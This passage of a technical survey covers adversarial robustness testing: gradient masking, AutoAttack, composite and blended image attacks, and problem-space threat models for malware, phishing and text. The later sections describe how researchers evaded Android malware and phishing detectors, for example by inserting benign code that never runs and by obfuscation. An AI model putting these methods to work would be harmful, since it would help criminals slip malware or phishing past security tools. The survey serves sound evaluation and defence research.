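The networks trained on all three kinds of noise learned similar thresholds. Nobody designed these networks to hide their gradients, but adversarial training rewards a network for low loss on the images the attack finds, and misleading the attack lowers that loss just as well as withstanding it. The ℓ∞ network had a lower loss against ℓ2 gradient attacks than the network trained on those attacks.

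Maini and colleagues found the same pattern in their own MNIST networks. The network trained on all three kinds of noise for every image had 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but 45.4% under a gradient-free attack. The MSD-trained network had fewer threshold filters, and its accuracies under the two attacks were almost identical (70.4% and 70.7%). This correlation fits the explanation, though it covers only a few networks.

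MNIST's black-and-white pixels make thresholds unusually effective, but other causes can mask gradients on colour photographs. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. Three white-box ℓ1 attacks left its accuracy between 72.6% and 78.9%, close to its clean accuracy of 79.4%. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced the defence's accuracy to 20.2%.

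#### Checks that reveal masking

The most useful check is to run a gradient-free attack in every norm, because the ℓ∞ network above masked gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but not for the ℓ∞ attack it was trained on. If the gradient-free attack breaks many images that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Finding few such images is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because gradient-free attacks are often less effective even on networks with useful gradients.

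Raising the budget is another way to check the attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a model can do no better than giving the same answer every time. If a ten-class model still scores well above 10% at that budget, the attack is missing perturbations that are known to exist. If the search has converged, adding steps and restarts should also make little difference.

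To find the cause, a tester can plot the loss for mixtures of two perturbations of the same image, one from a gradient attack and one from a gradient-free attack. Tramèr and Boneh did this and saw sharp steps in the loss along the direction that PGD had missed. They also inspected the first-layer weights, which works only when the mechanism is as simple as a threshold.

### How the best attack changes with the norm and the model

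In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) tested 576 attacks and found that none was the best for its norm against every model. They built the attacks by taking well-known ones apart and recombining the pieces: four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, steps for three norms (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), four optimisers, and two optional features, such as a random start. These choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

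The attacks were tested on seven datasets, covering images, network traffic, phishing and malware. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget formed a combined curve, and each attack was ranked by the area between its own accuracy curve and the combined one. No attack matched the combined curve at every budget.

Attack rankings also changed with the norm and with how the model was trained. On MNIST, attacks that did well in one norm often did poorly in another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. In one comparison under ℓ2 budgets, the ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. A tester should therefore not choose attacks by their success on an undefended model.

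The results also show that the theory of best steps doesn't always predict which attack is stronger. In half of 42 comparisons under ℓ2 budgets, attacks with ℓ∞ steps did better than attacks with ℓ2 steps. The theory applies only to a single small step, and a sequence of locally best steps may not end at the most damaging perturbation.

Sheatsley and colleagues build the best-of-all curve by picking the best attack for each budget, not for each input, so it does not show union accuracy, although the paper describes it as an upper bound on attack performance. If attacks A and B from the ten-image example had the same budget, the curve would show the 60% accuracy under A, but an attacker who chose between them for each image would reduce accuracy to 40%. Each of the 576 attacks uses the steps of only one norm, so the study did not test any attack that switches between norms as MSD does.

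### Current practice

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the usual advice, from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, to use several different attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that they have converged. Much of this is now automated for single norms. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defences.

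AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth is Square Attack, which needs no gradients. All the settings are fixed, so a researcher cannot make a defence look better by tuning the attack badly. This matters because robustness scores are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out.

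For a union, testers run AutoAttack once per norm and combine the results image by image. Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 44.6% for a small CIFAR-10 network against AutoAttack, with the now common radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Running AutoAttack in only one norm is not enough, even though it combines several attacks. *Reducing information dependency* used only ℓ∞ noise, on 1,024 images, which may be adequate for a study of privacy but would not support a claim about several norms.

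AutoAttack is a minimum standard, since a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for the defence would find. Adapting the attack is especially important when a defence treats each norm differently. Some defences first classify the type of perturbation in an image and then pass the image to a network specialised for that type. An attack on the specialised networks alone would miss perturbations whose type is misclassified, so the tester has to attack the whole system. Jiang and Singh regard this reliance on correct detection as a weakness.

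AutoAttack also covers only norm-bounded noise, so a union that includes rotations needs a grid search over angles and shifts as well.

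## Building attacks that apply several perturbations in sequence

The order of two perturbations can change the final image. Suppose one step adds 0.2 to every pixel value and another multiplies every value by 1.5. If the attacker adds first, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.6 and then 0.9. If the attacker multiplies first, the same pixel becomes 0.6 and then 0.8.

The results differ by 0.1 because multiplying last also scales the added 0.2 up to 0.3. Without clipping, this difference is the same for every pixel, so an attacker who multiplies first could still reach 0.9 by adding 0.3 instead of 0.2. The order matters in this example only because the brightness change is limited. If that limit is ±0.2 and the factor must be between 0.7 and 1.3, brightening first allows a total shift of up to 0.26 at a factor of 1.3 but only 0.14 at 0.7. Multiplying first allows up to 0.20 at both. Each order can therefore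 produce some images that the other can't.

Whether order matters also depends on how each operation is defined. Some software changes contrast by scaling each pixel's difference from the image's average, instead of multiplying the pixel values themselves. With this definition, brightening shifts the average and every pixel by the same amount, so brightening before or after the contrast change gives the same image unless pixel values are clipped. A threat model should therefore give a formula for each operation as well as the permitted orders.

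### Types, order and strength

An attacker who composes perturbations must choose which types to use, their order and the strength of each. With six types available, there are 63 ways to choose at least one, and 1,956 sequences if order matters. All six can be applied in 720 orders. If each type has ten possible strengths, those 720 orders alone give 720 million candidate images for every original.

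No tester can try every combination of perturbation types, orders and strengths, so practical attacks fix some of these choices and search the others. Strength is the easiest to search because the loss usually changes smoothly with it, so an attack can follow gradients. Types and orders are discrete, so an attack must either search them without gradients or make them continuous.

### Recolouring and evolved sequences

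Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, designed a colour change that an attacker can combine with older perturbations such as noise and warping. It applies a single function to all pixels, so pixels that start with the same colour still match afterwards. The attack sets a new colour for each point on a grid in colour space and interpolates colours between grid points from the eight surrounding ones. Gradient steps adjust the new colours, a hard limit restricts how far each colour can move, and a penalty discourages neighbouring grid points from moving differently.

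A uniform change of colour can be fairly large before people notice it, while noise can alter each pixel separately. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two produces images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.5, and the attacker may scale all values by up to 10% and then use noise to change each by up to 0.03. Scaling up by 10% gives 0.88 and 0.55, and noise can then lower the second value to 0.52. Noise alone cannot raise the first value by 0.08, and scaling alone cannot raise the first value by 10% and the second by only 4%.

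This result describes which images the attacker can reach, but not how often a model misclassifies them. In experiments, recolouring alone reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%, and a combination of attacks reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi also report that combining attacks made them stronger without increasing the LPIPS distance from the original image. This is better evidence than the low accuracies that the perturbation types complement each other, although it depends on how well LPIPS matches the differences people see.

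Their theorem fixes the order, with the uniform change first and noise second. In their 2021 paper *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm to search for sequences. The algorithm starts with many candidate sequences, keeps the most successful, and recombines and alters them to create new ones. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it also works when a choice has no gradient. According to Hsiung and colleagues, the sequences were stronger than single attacks, but the method had to search ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise and a set of semantic corruptions separately.

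If every attack algorithm in a sequence searches the same ℓ∞ ball and the final image stays in that ball, the sequence is a more thorough search for one perturbation type, not a mixed attack.

### The composite adversarial attack

The composite adversarial attack of Hsiung and colleagues searches over both the order and the strength of six perturbations, each within a fixed range.

| Component | What it does | Range |
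|---|---|---|
| Hue | turns every colour around the colour wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplies the saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | rotates the image | −10° to 10° |
| Brightness | adds to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise | changes each pixel value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

For each image, the attack works as follows.

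1. Choose a starting order, and a random strength within the range of each component.
2. Apply the first component, then adjust its strength in up to ten gradient steps.
3. Keep the resulting image and do the same with the next component, until all have had their turn.
4. If the model still classifies the image correctly, choose a new order and start again from the original. Try at most five orders.

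In the tests, the attack stops as soon as the model makes an error, even if it has not yet used every component.

#### Adjusting the strengths

If δ is the strength of one component and L the loss, each gradient step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ)),

where the clipping keeps δ within its range. This is PGD applied to the component's settings, of which every component except noise has only one.

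For example, suppose an image has three pixel values, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and raising them changes the loss at rates of 2, 1 and −2. Brightening raises all three equally, which changes the loss at a rate of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the attack increases the brightness. A larger contrast factor raises each value in proportion to its size, which gives a rate of 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.1, so the attack reduces the factor.

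The step size is 2.5 times half the width of the range, divided by the number of steps. For brightness with ten steps, this is 2.5 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.05. The steps can add up to 0.5, enough to reach any point in the range from any starting point.

#### Learning the order

The order of the components is a discrete choice, so the attack cannot compute a gradient for it directly. Instead, it represents the order as a matrix Z, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each component. The entry z_ij is the weight of component j at position i, and each row and column sums to 1. A definite order has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, while other values represent a mixture of possible orders.

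To find out which weights to increase, the attack builds a surrogate image. At each position, it applies all the components separately to the current image and takes the weighted average of the results:

x_i = Σ_j z_ij · A_j(x_(i−1); δ_j),

where A_j applies component j with its current strength δ_j. The surrogate only guides the search. It may contain double exposures from rotation, for instance, which the attacker could not produce with any real sequence.

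Suppose the two components are adding 0.2 and multiplying by 1.5, and all four weights start at 0.5. For the pixel of 0.4, both operations give 0.6 at the first position, so the average is 0.6. At the second position, adding gives 0.8 and multiplying gives 0.9, so the surrogate pixel is 0.85.

If the loss rises by 10 for each unit increase in this pixel, its derivatives with respect to the two weights in the second row are 8 for brightening and 9 for multiplying. Both derivatives in the first row are 7.5, since the two operations have the same effect there. The attack adds each derivative to the corresponding weight and takes the exponential of the result, so that every entry is positive. It then applies Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. In full, the update is

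Z ← Sinkhorn(exp(Z + ∂L/∂Z)),

with 20 rounds of normalisation. In the example, the weights become the following.

| Position | Brighten | Multiply |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The matrix now favours brightening first, which is the order that takes the pixel to 0.9.

The last step converts the weights into a definite order. Hsiung and colleagues write that they use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items one to one that maximizes the total weight, but their printed formula takes the largest entry in each row, which can give a different result.

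| Position | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Taking the largest entry in each row gives A, A, C, which uses A twice and leaves out B. The Hungarian algorithm gives B, A, C, with a total weight of 1.40. A reimplementation of the attack should use the algorithm instead of the printed formula, unless the threat model allows repeats.

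### Interpreting the composite attack's results

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added components to the attack one by one and measured the accuracy of several networks, including an ordinary one and one trained on ℓ∞ noise.

| Components | Ordinary network | Network trained on ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% |
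| All except noise | 21.1% | 9.0% |
| All six | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The accuracy of the network trained on noise falls from 38.1% under hue changes to 2.8% under all six components, but noise alone is a stronger attack than hue changes, reducing accuracy to 33.5%, or 28.9% with AutoAttack. Noise alone already reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so the last row can't show whether mixing strengthens the attack on that network.

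#### Comparison with a choosing attacker

Hsiung and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but their results for single components bound it. The table gives the share of originally correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that each component, applied alone, caused a network trained on ℓ∞ noise to misclassify.

| Component alone | Images broken |
|---|---|
| Hue | 19.3% |
| Saturation | 2.6% |
| Rotation | 9.3% |
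| Brightness | 11.7% |
| Contrast | 8.4% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 38.6% |

An attacker who chose one of the first five components for each image would break at most 51.3% of images, even if no image were vulnerable to more than one component. The composite attack with the same five broke 75.5%, so combining them clearly helped, at least relative to these single attacks. Adding noise as a sixth component raises the maximum for choosing one component to 89.9%, or 94.7% with AutoAttack's figure for noise, while the composite attack broke 95.8%. This is weaker evidence that combining helps, because a slightly better search for single perturbations could remove such a small margin.

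The same calculation is inconclusive for the ImageNet network trained on noise. The shares of images that the first five components broke separately add up to 91.9%, and the composite attack with those five broke 85.6%. Mixing may still have helped, since many images were probably vulnerable to more than one component, but proving this would require knowing which images each component broke.

Because the attack stops once an image is misclassified, an image counted as an error under six components may have failed after the first one, and changing the order can put a different component first. The composite attack therefore covers part of what an attacker who can choose among perturbations can do, and its success rate does not measure how many errors required a combination of perturbations.

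#### What the full ranges allow

Each component keeps its full range when combined with the others. The low accuracies therefore show that these networks are unreliable over the full set of permitted images, but not that the components interact when distortion is held equal or that people would still recognise every image.

Some permitted combinations remove much of the picture. For example, raising brightness by 0.2 and then scaling contrast by 1.3 turns every pixel value above about 0.57 into 1. Rotating the hue by up to 180° may also change the correct label for objects that people recognise partly by colour, such as lemons. The results should therefore be treated as a stress test unless people have labelled the most extreme combinations.

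#### Learned and random orders

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on noise had 10.8% accuracy against the six-component attack with random orders and 3.7% with a learned order. Without the noise component, its accuracy was 31.5% with random orders and 21.3% with a learned order. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-component test ten times with different starting points, and the attack was significantly stronger with the learned order against every model.

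Part of the advantage may come from a simple rule about when to apply the noise. In a separate ImageNet test, Hsiung and colleagues paired noise with one other perturbation and tried both orders. The table gives the share of images on which each order succeeded against the network trained on noise.

| Other component | Noise last | Noise first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
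| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

Attacks that added noise last were stronger every time. The attack adjusts one component at a time, so it can fit noise added last to the finished image, but it fits noise added first to an image that the next step will alter. Adding noise before increasing the contrast broke 9.4 percentage points fewer images, even though the contrast step also enlarges the noise, because the attack's search failed to exploit the larger changes this order allows.

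A random order of six components puts noise last one time in six. An attack that draws five random orders for an image has a 40% chance of never trying noise last. Comparing the learned order with a fixed order that ends in noise would therefore be a better test of the matrix method.

#### Comparison with AutoAttack's rankings

Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ list. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They report the following coefficients.

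| Rankings compared | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Composite attack with random order and with learned order | 0.16 |
| Composite attack with random order and AutoAttack | 0.36 |
| Composite attack with learned order and AutoAttack | 0.38 |

The labels are hard to interpret. The accompanying text refers to both the five-component and the six-component attack, so there should be two sets of coefficients, but only one appears. If the labels are right, the rankings from the two versions of the composite attack matched each other less closely than either matched AutoAttack's. This would suggest that the composite rankings are unstable, perhaps because the models' scores are close together.

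Ten models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. With ten models, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, and the measured value of 0.38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how weakly the two rankings are related, but it is a reason not to assume that the best model under AutoAttack is also the best under mixtures.

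### Blending attacks over several stages

Nafi and colleagues presented DASH at CVPR 2026. It combines the images that existing attacks produce, rather than operations such as rotation and recolouring. At each stage, ten attacks, most of them variants of PGD and its one-step version, alter the same image separately. DASH then passes a weighted average of the results to the next stage. The average can also include the unaltered input.

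DASH learns the weights for each stage by gradient descent on a loss that combines the model's confidence in the correct class with a penalty for low SSIM, the similarity measure introduced earlier. In the notation of Nafi and colleagues, this loss is

1.3 · f_y(x_a) + (1 − SSIM(x, x_a)),

where x is the original image, x_a the altered one and f_y the model's confidence in the correct class. After training, DASH uses the learned weights for all images. It searches over mixtures of attack algorithms, while the settings of each algorithm stay fixed.

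DASH's headline result is a success rate 20.63 percentage points higher than that of AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be hard to see. It comes from one adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100. Nafi and colleagues tested the model on its own and with each of four defences that clean up the image before classification, such as JPEG compression. Averaged over these five settings, DASH succeeded on 99.77% of images and AdvAD on 79.14%. DASH also had the better SSIM score, 94.43 out of 100 against 83.18.

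However, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, one of the ten that DASH combines, did better than AdvAD, averaging 84.14% when the researchers tuned it separately. Without a clean-up step, it matched DASH by succeeding on 100% of images, so DASH's advantage over it comes entirely from the settings with clean-up. Nafi and colleagues explain that the Carlini–Wagner loss stops providing gradients once the model makes an error, while DASH continues to lower the model's confidence in the correct class. Some of DASH's gain may therefore come from continuing to alter images after the model makes an error, which an attacker could also do with a single attack.

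DASH's images also transferred well to other models. Images made against the same CIFAR-100 model fooled two others 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for the best competing attack. With a different source model, though, DASH did slightly worse than AdvAD, at 63.3% compared with 64.7%.

#### How much the extra stages contribute

On the CIFAR-100 model, DASH averaged 51.88% with one stage and 99.49% with two. Nafi and colleagues suggest that chaining helps the attack escape poor local optima. But the extra stage also distorted the images more, raising the average LPIPS distance from 0.0027 to 0.0115 and lowering SSIM from 98.48 to 94.59.

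The ℓ∞ attacks in DASH have a budget of 7/255, and a weighted average of images within that budget stays within it. But if each stage measures the budget from the image it receives, two stages can change a pixel value by up to 14/255 and three by up to 21/255. The SSIM penalty discourages large changes but doesn't strictly limit them. Part of the jump from one stage to two may therefore come from the larger permitted change. A tester could check this by limiting the total distance from the original image and varying the number of stages.

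For the same reason, DASH's success rates fit a threat model in which the attacker must keep images similar to the original but has no norm limit. They are not comparable with scores for a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

### Signs that a combined attack has failed

#### Mixtures weaker than their parts

Every range in the composite attack includes a neutral setting, such as no rotation or a contrast factor of 1, so a combination of perturbations can reproduce any one of its components alone. If the combination fools the model on fewer images than one of its components does, the search has missed some successful attacks.

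When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted the strengths of all six components at the same time, the combined attack was weaker than noise alone. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, noise alone broke 100% of the images, while the combined attack broke 80.7% in random order and 91.5% in learned order. Adjusting the components one after another restored the figure to 100%. Hsiung and colleagues think that optimising more variables together made the search harder. The same problem occurred on a network trained on composite attacks, where noise alone broke 48.2% and the jointly adjusted attack in random order broke 39.7%.

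Blends can also fail because averaging may cancel changes. If one attack raises a pixel by 0.02 and another lowers it by 0.02, their equal blend leaves it unchanged. This may help explain why one-stage DASH did much worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack. But that comparison does not isolate the effect of the search, because the blend was also less visible and the researchers had tuned the Carlini–Wagner attack separately.

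Adding more attacks to the pool does not reliably help either. Nafi and colleagues tried a pool of nine attacks with no option to leave the input unchanged, and it averaged 95.43%. A pool of only six of those attacks plus that option averaged 99.82% and had a better SSIM score. A mixed attack should therefore be able to skip components. It should also start at least one run from the best single perturbation, and the tester should count an image as a model failure if either the mixture or any permitted single attack succeeds.

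#### Local optima

Within a pass, the composite attack does not revise the strength it chose for an earlier perturbation. If it chooses the rotation before adding noise, it picks the angle that is most damaging without noise, though another angle might leave the image more vulnerable to the noise that follows. Trying a different order could find a better combination, but the attack tries only five of the 720 possible orders.

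Later steps can also undo a success. When Hsiung and colleagues turned off early stopping, the attack's success rate fell by about 2%. On some images, the attack had evidently caused an error and then reversed it by continuing to change the image. An attack should save every image that fools the model and is allowed by the threat model, instead of returning only the last one.

The usual check is to restart from other strengths, as with single attacks. Exhaustive grid search is another, but the computation it needs grows quickly. Ten strengths for each of five components give 100,000 combinations for a single order, whereas the composite attack with ten steps and five restarts needs about 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 updates. In Hsiung and colleagues' comparison, the gradient search succeeded on more images than the grid search and took much less time.

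This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that a grid works better for rotations and shifts, because a fine grid is practical with three parameters but not with five or six. A tester can combine the methods by trying a grid of angles, running the gradient search on the other components for each angle, and keeping the worst result.

#### Clipping that erases earlier steps

Clipping can remove a perturbation that an earlier step added. Suppose noise changes a pixel of 0.7 to somewhere between 0.67 and 0.73. If the attacker then adds 0.2 and multiplies by 1.3, the result exceeds 1 for every value in that range, and clipping sets it to 1. The gradient with respect to the noise is then zero at that pixel, so the attacker can't use it to improve the noise there.

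To check whether a later step erases an earlier one, a tester can remove the earlier step from a finished sequence, keep the others the same, and compare the two images. If they are nearly identical, a later step has erased the removed one. Counting the pixels at exactly 0 or 1 after each operation shows where this happened. Moving the noise to the end often helps, as does clipping only after the last operation, provided the threat model allows intermediate values outside the normal range.

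Hue needs to wrap round because the colour wheel has no end, but the formula that Hsiung and colleagues print cuts it off at 0° and 360°. If an attacker shifts the hue by 120°, blue moves from 240° to 360°, which is red. Magenta should move from 300° to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or yellow, but the printed formula stops it at 360°. Blue and magenta areas therefore both become red, and any boundary that depended on their difference in hue disappears.

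## Writing mixed threat models for malware, phishing pages and text

Changing an image's pixels always produces another image, but changing a program may stop it from running. A phishing page has to look right and still collect the victim's password, and a sentence has to keep its meaning. Norms don't measure these properties, so a threat model for such inputs has to list the permitted edits and specify what they must preserve. A mixed attack is then a sequence that uses at least two kinds of edit from the list.

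### Why norms fit poorly

Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position, so a position-by-position comparison shows changes almost everywhere. The Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, is only 1. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, use this distance to limit changes to Windows malware. For spam, they suggest limiting the number of words an attacker inserts or misspells.

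These are better measures of size, but a small change can still do a lot of damage. Demetrio and colleagues warn that a single misplaced byte will most likely corrupt a program. Similarly, adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while replacing several words with synonyms may leave the meaning intact. The threat model therefore needs one rule for what has to survive and another for how much may change. Demetrio and colleagues write the attack as a search for the δ that maximises

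L(h(x; δ), y), subject to g(δ) ≤ ε.

Here δ specifies the edits and their settings, and g measures their total size in a unit that suits the input. The edits are applied to the input x by h, which includes only edits that preserve the input's content or function. For a mixed attack, g could count the edits or add up their costs, as Allagan and colleagues did for phishing sites.

A phishing page must keep both its appearance and its function, as *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper measures appearance by the average difference between images of the page before and after the changes. This average can miss a small but vital change, such as a missing login button, so a tester should also check that the page's form still works.

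### Four constraints on a sequence of edits

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the real object, such as a program or a text, from the features a model computes from it. The paper argues that anyone designing an attack on real objects should define four constraints.

1. Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically.
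2. Preserved semantics are the properties that must survive. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
3. Plausibility means that a person who inspects the altered object would believe it is genuine. This usually requires human judges.
4. Robustness to preprocessing means that routine steps such as removing unused code or filtering noise do not undo the edits.

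The attack is a sequence of transformations, T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁, with T₁ applied first. This is sequential composition, but it limits the finished object instead of setting a radius for each step. The table applies the four constraints and a size limit to three kinds of input.

| | Malware | Phishing page | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted edits | Adding, renaming or hiding parts of the program | Changing the page's code or its visible design | Changing characters, words or sentences |
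| What must survive | The malicious function, tested by running the program in isolation | The appearance and the working form, tested in a browser | The meaning, judged by readers |
| Plausibility | Size and permissions are normal for such programs | Nothing alerts the victim | It reads like ordinary writing |
| Preprocessing | Removal of unused code | Loading the page before analysing it | Spelling correction |
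| Size limit | Bytes, edits or cost | Edits or cost | Altered words |

Strictly speaking, Pierazzi and colleagues require preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged. This requirement can be too demanding, because an object may change during preprocessing and still fool the model. A tester can instead run the preprocessing and check whether the attack still succeeds.

Their own attack on Android malware detectors shows how misleading a norm can be. It added code from harmless apps to malicious ones and ensured that the added code never ran. The targets were a standard detector and a version hardened to make attackers change more features. The attack produced an evasive version of every detected app that the researchers' software could process without an error, usually in under 100 seconds. The hardened detector forced the attack to change more features, but this took little extra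 work because one piece of added code can change many features at once. A limit on the number of changed features would have made the hardened detector look much safer than it was.

Whether this is a mixed attack depends on how the threat model defines its types, as with a rotation and a shift. If all added code counts as one type, the attack is not mixed, no matter how many pieces the attacker adds.

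### Counting the permitted sequences

Suppose an attacker wants a model to misjudge the review "The film was bad." Readers must still understand that the reviewer disliked the film. The attacker may use up to two of the following edits and may repeat an edit.

- N replaces "bad" with "not good".
- D deletes the second-last word.
- A adds the sentence "I saw it on Friday." at the end.

There are 3 sequences of one edit and 3 × 3 = 9 sequences of two, so 12 in all. In the table, ND means N, then D.

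| Sequence | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| N | The film was not good. | Permitted |
| D | The film bad. | Permitted |
| A | The film was bad. I saw it on Friday. | Permitted |
| NN | The film was not good. | Same text as N |
| ND | The film was good. | Meaning reversed |
| NA | The film was not good. I saw it on Friday. | Permitted |
| DN | The film not good. | Permitted |
| DD | The bad. | Meaning lost |
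| DA | The film bad. I saw it on Friday. | Permitted |
| AN | The film was not good. I saw it on Friday. | Same text as NA |
| AD | The film was bad. I saw it Friday. | Permitted |
| AA | The film was bad. I saw it on Friday. I saw it on Friday. | Implausible |

The sequences ND and DD break the preserved property, which leaves ten. The plausibility rule removes AA, leaving nine. These produce seven different texts, because NN produces the same text as N, and AN the same text as NA.

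N and D each preserve the meaning when used alone, but applying D after N reverses it. Checking each edit separately would miss this, so the tests have to run on the finished text.

Preprocessing reduces the options further. If the platform first runs a grammar checker that restores a missing "was", the texts from D, DN and DA become the original text, the text from N and the text from A, respectively. This leaves the attacker with N, A, NA and AD. Deletion no longer works alone but still works after A, so a tester who discarded it after testing it alone would miss AD, one of the two remaining mixtures.

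A cost limit gives different counts. If N and D cost 1 each, A costs 2 and the limit is 2, the attacker cannot combine A with anything. Without the grammar checker, DN is then the only mixture left.

### Features that no real file could have

The usual error in this research is to change features in ways that no real file or page could match. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes two features that some phishing detectors compute from a page's links. The first indicates phishing if links to other sites outnumber links within the site. The second indicates phishing if more than 30% of the links lead to other sites. Whenever the first indicates phishing, more than half of the links lead to other sites, so the second must indicate it too. An attack that fools the detector by changing only the second feature to "legitimate" therefore relies on a combination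 of features that no real page could have.

A feasible edit may cause other changes. Adding a function to a program may also require adding the components it depends on, and each component can change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. A tester who combines several edits therefore has to build the altered object and recompute its features, rather than add up the feature changes each edit causes alone.

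Tests on features alone can still show that a model is safe from real attacks, if they cover every feasible change to the features and find none that fools the model. This follows from a proof by Pierazzi and colleagues that a real attack can exist only if some feasible change does fool it. A successful attack on the features doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because there may be no working file with those features.

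### Mixtures of attacks on malware detectors

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested what they call a mixture of attacks on Android malware detectors. For one dataset, they added 42,333 harmless apps to the 5,615 malicious ones in Drebin. The other, from the Androzoo archive, had 15,467 malicious and 91,295 harmless apps from the second half of 2017. The detectors represented each app with 10,000 features, each recording whether the app had a certain component, permission or similar property.

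The attacker could add many of these features and hide some of them. Li and Li ruled out direct changes to one group, the permissions an app actually uses, because these depend on other features and changing them alone could describe an app that cannot exist.

The attacks included four versions of PGD, three of them based on the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Li and Li combined them in two ways. The "max" attack runs all four on an app and keeps the most damaging result. The iterative "max" attack repeats this for up to five rounds, starting each round from the previous result. The table gives the share of 800 malicious Drebin apps that each detector missed, including the 2–3% it missed without any attack.

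| Detector | Best single PGD attack | "Max" | Iterative "max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on one PGD attack | 51.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Trained on the "max" attack | 27.6% | 28.9% | 34.9% |
| Several networks together, trained on the "max" attack | 18.3% | 29.0% | 61.8% |

On Androzoo, the single network trained on the "max" attack missed 57.8% of apps under that attack and 70.3% under the iterative version.

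The four PGD attacks differed only in how they searched the same set of permitted changes, although the first strategy resembles a choosing attacker and the second a mixing attacker. The increase from 29.0% to 61.8% is therefore evidence that the shorter search missed many successful attacks, not that combining types of edit helps.

#### Combining real edits

Another test in the same study is closer to a mixed attack. Li and Li applied four standard techniques for disguising code, separately and then together, without using any knowledge of the detector. On Androzoo, the single network trained on the "max" attack detected 86.7% of apps under the most effective technique alone and 48.3% under all four, but the group of networks detected every app under all four. On Drebin, even the ordinary network detected 90.7% under all four.

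The Androzoo result rests on few apps. All the percentages for the combination are multiples of 1/29, and those for the most effective single technique are multiples of 1/105. The disguising tool therefore probably worked on only about 29 of the 800 apps with the combination and about 105 with the single technique. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of app. A fair comparison would use only apps on which every version worked.

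#### Whether the altered apps still worked

Li and Li used an extended version of the iterative attack to produce 800 altered Drebin apps as actual files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners. Most of the altered files triggered fewer than 25 scanners, whereas about 99% of the originals had triggered at least 24. Every file triggered at least one scanner.

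They then tried to run ten of the altered apps. Two could not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. With so few apps, the true share that still worked could be from about 9% to 76%. An app that no longer runs is not a successful attack even if every scanner misses it, so the results from the features and the scanners probably overstate the threat.

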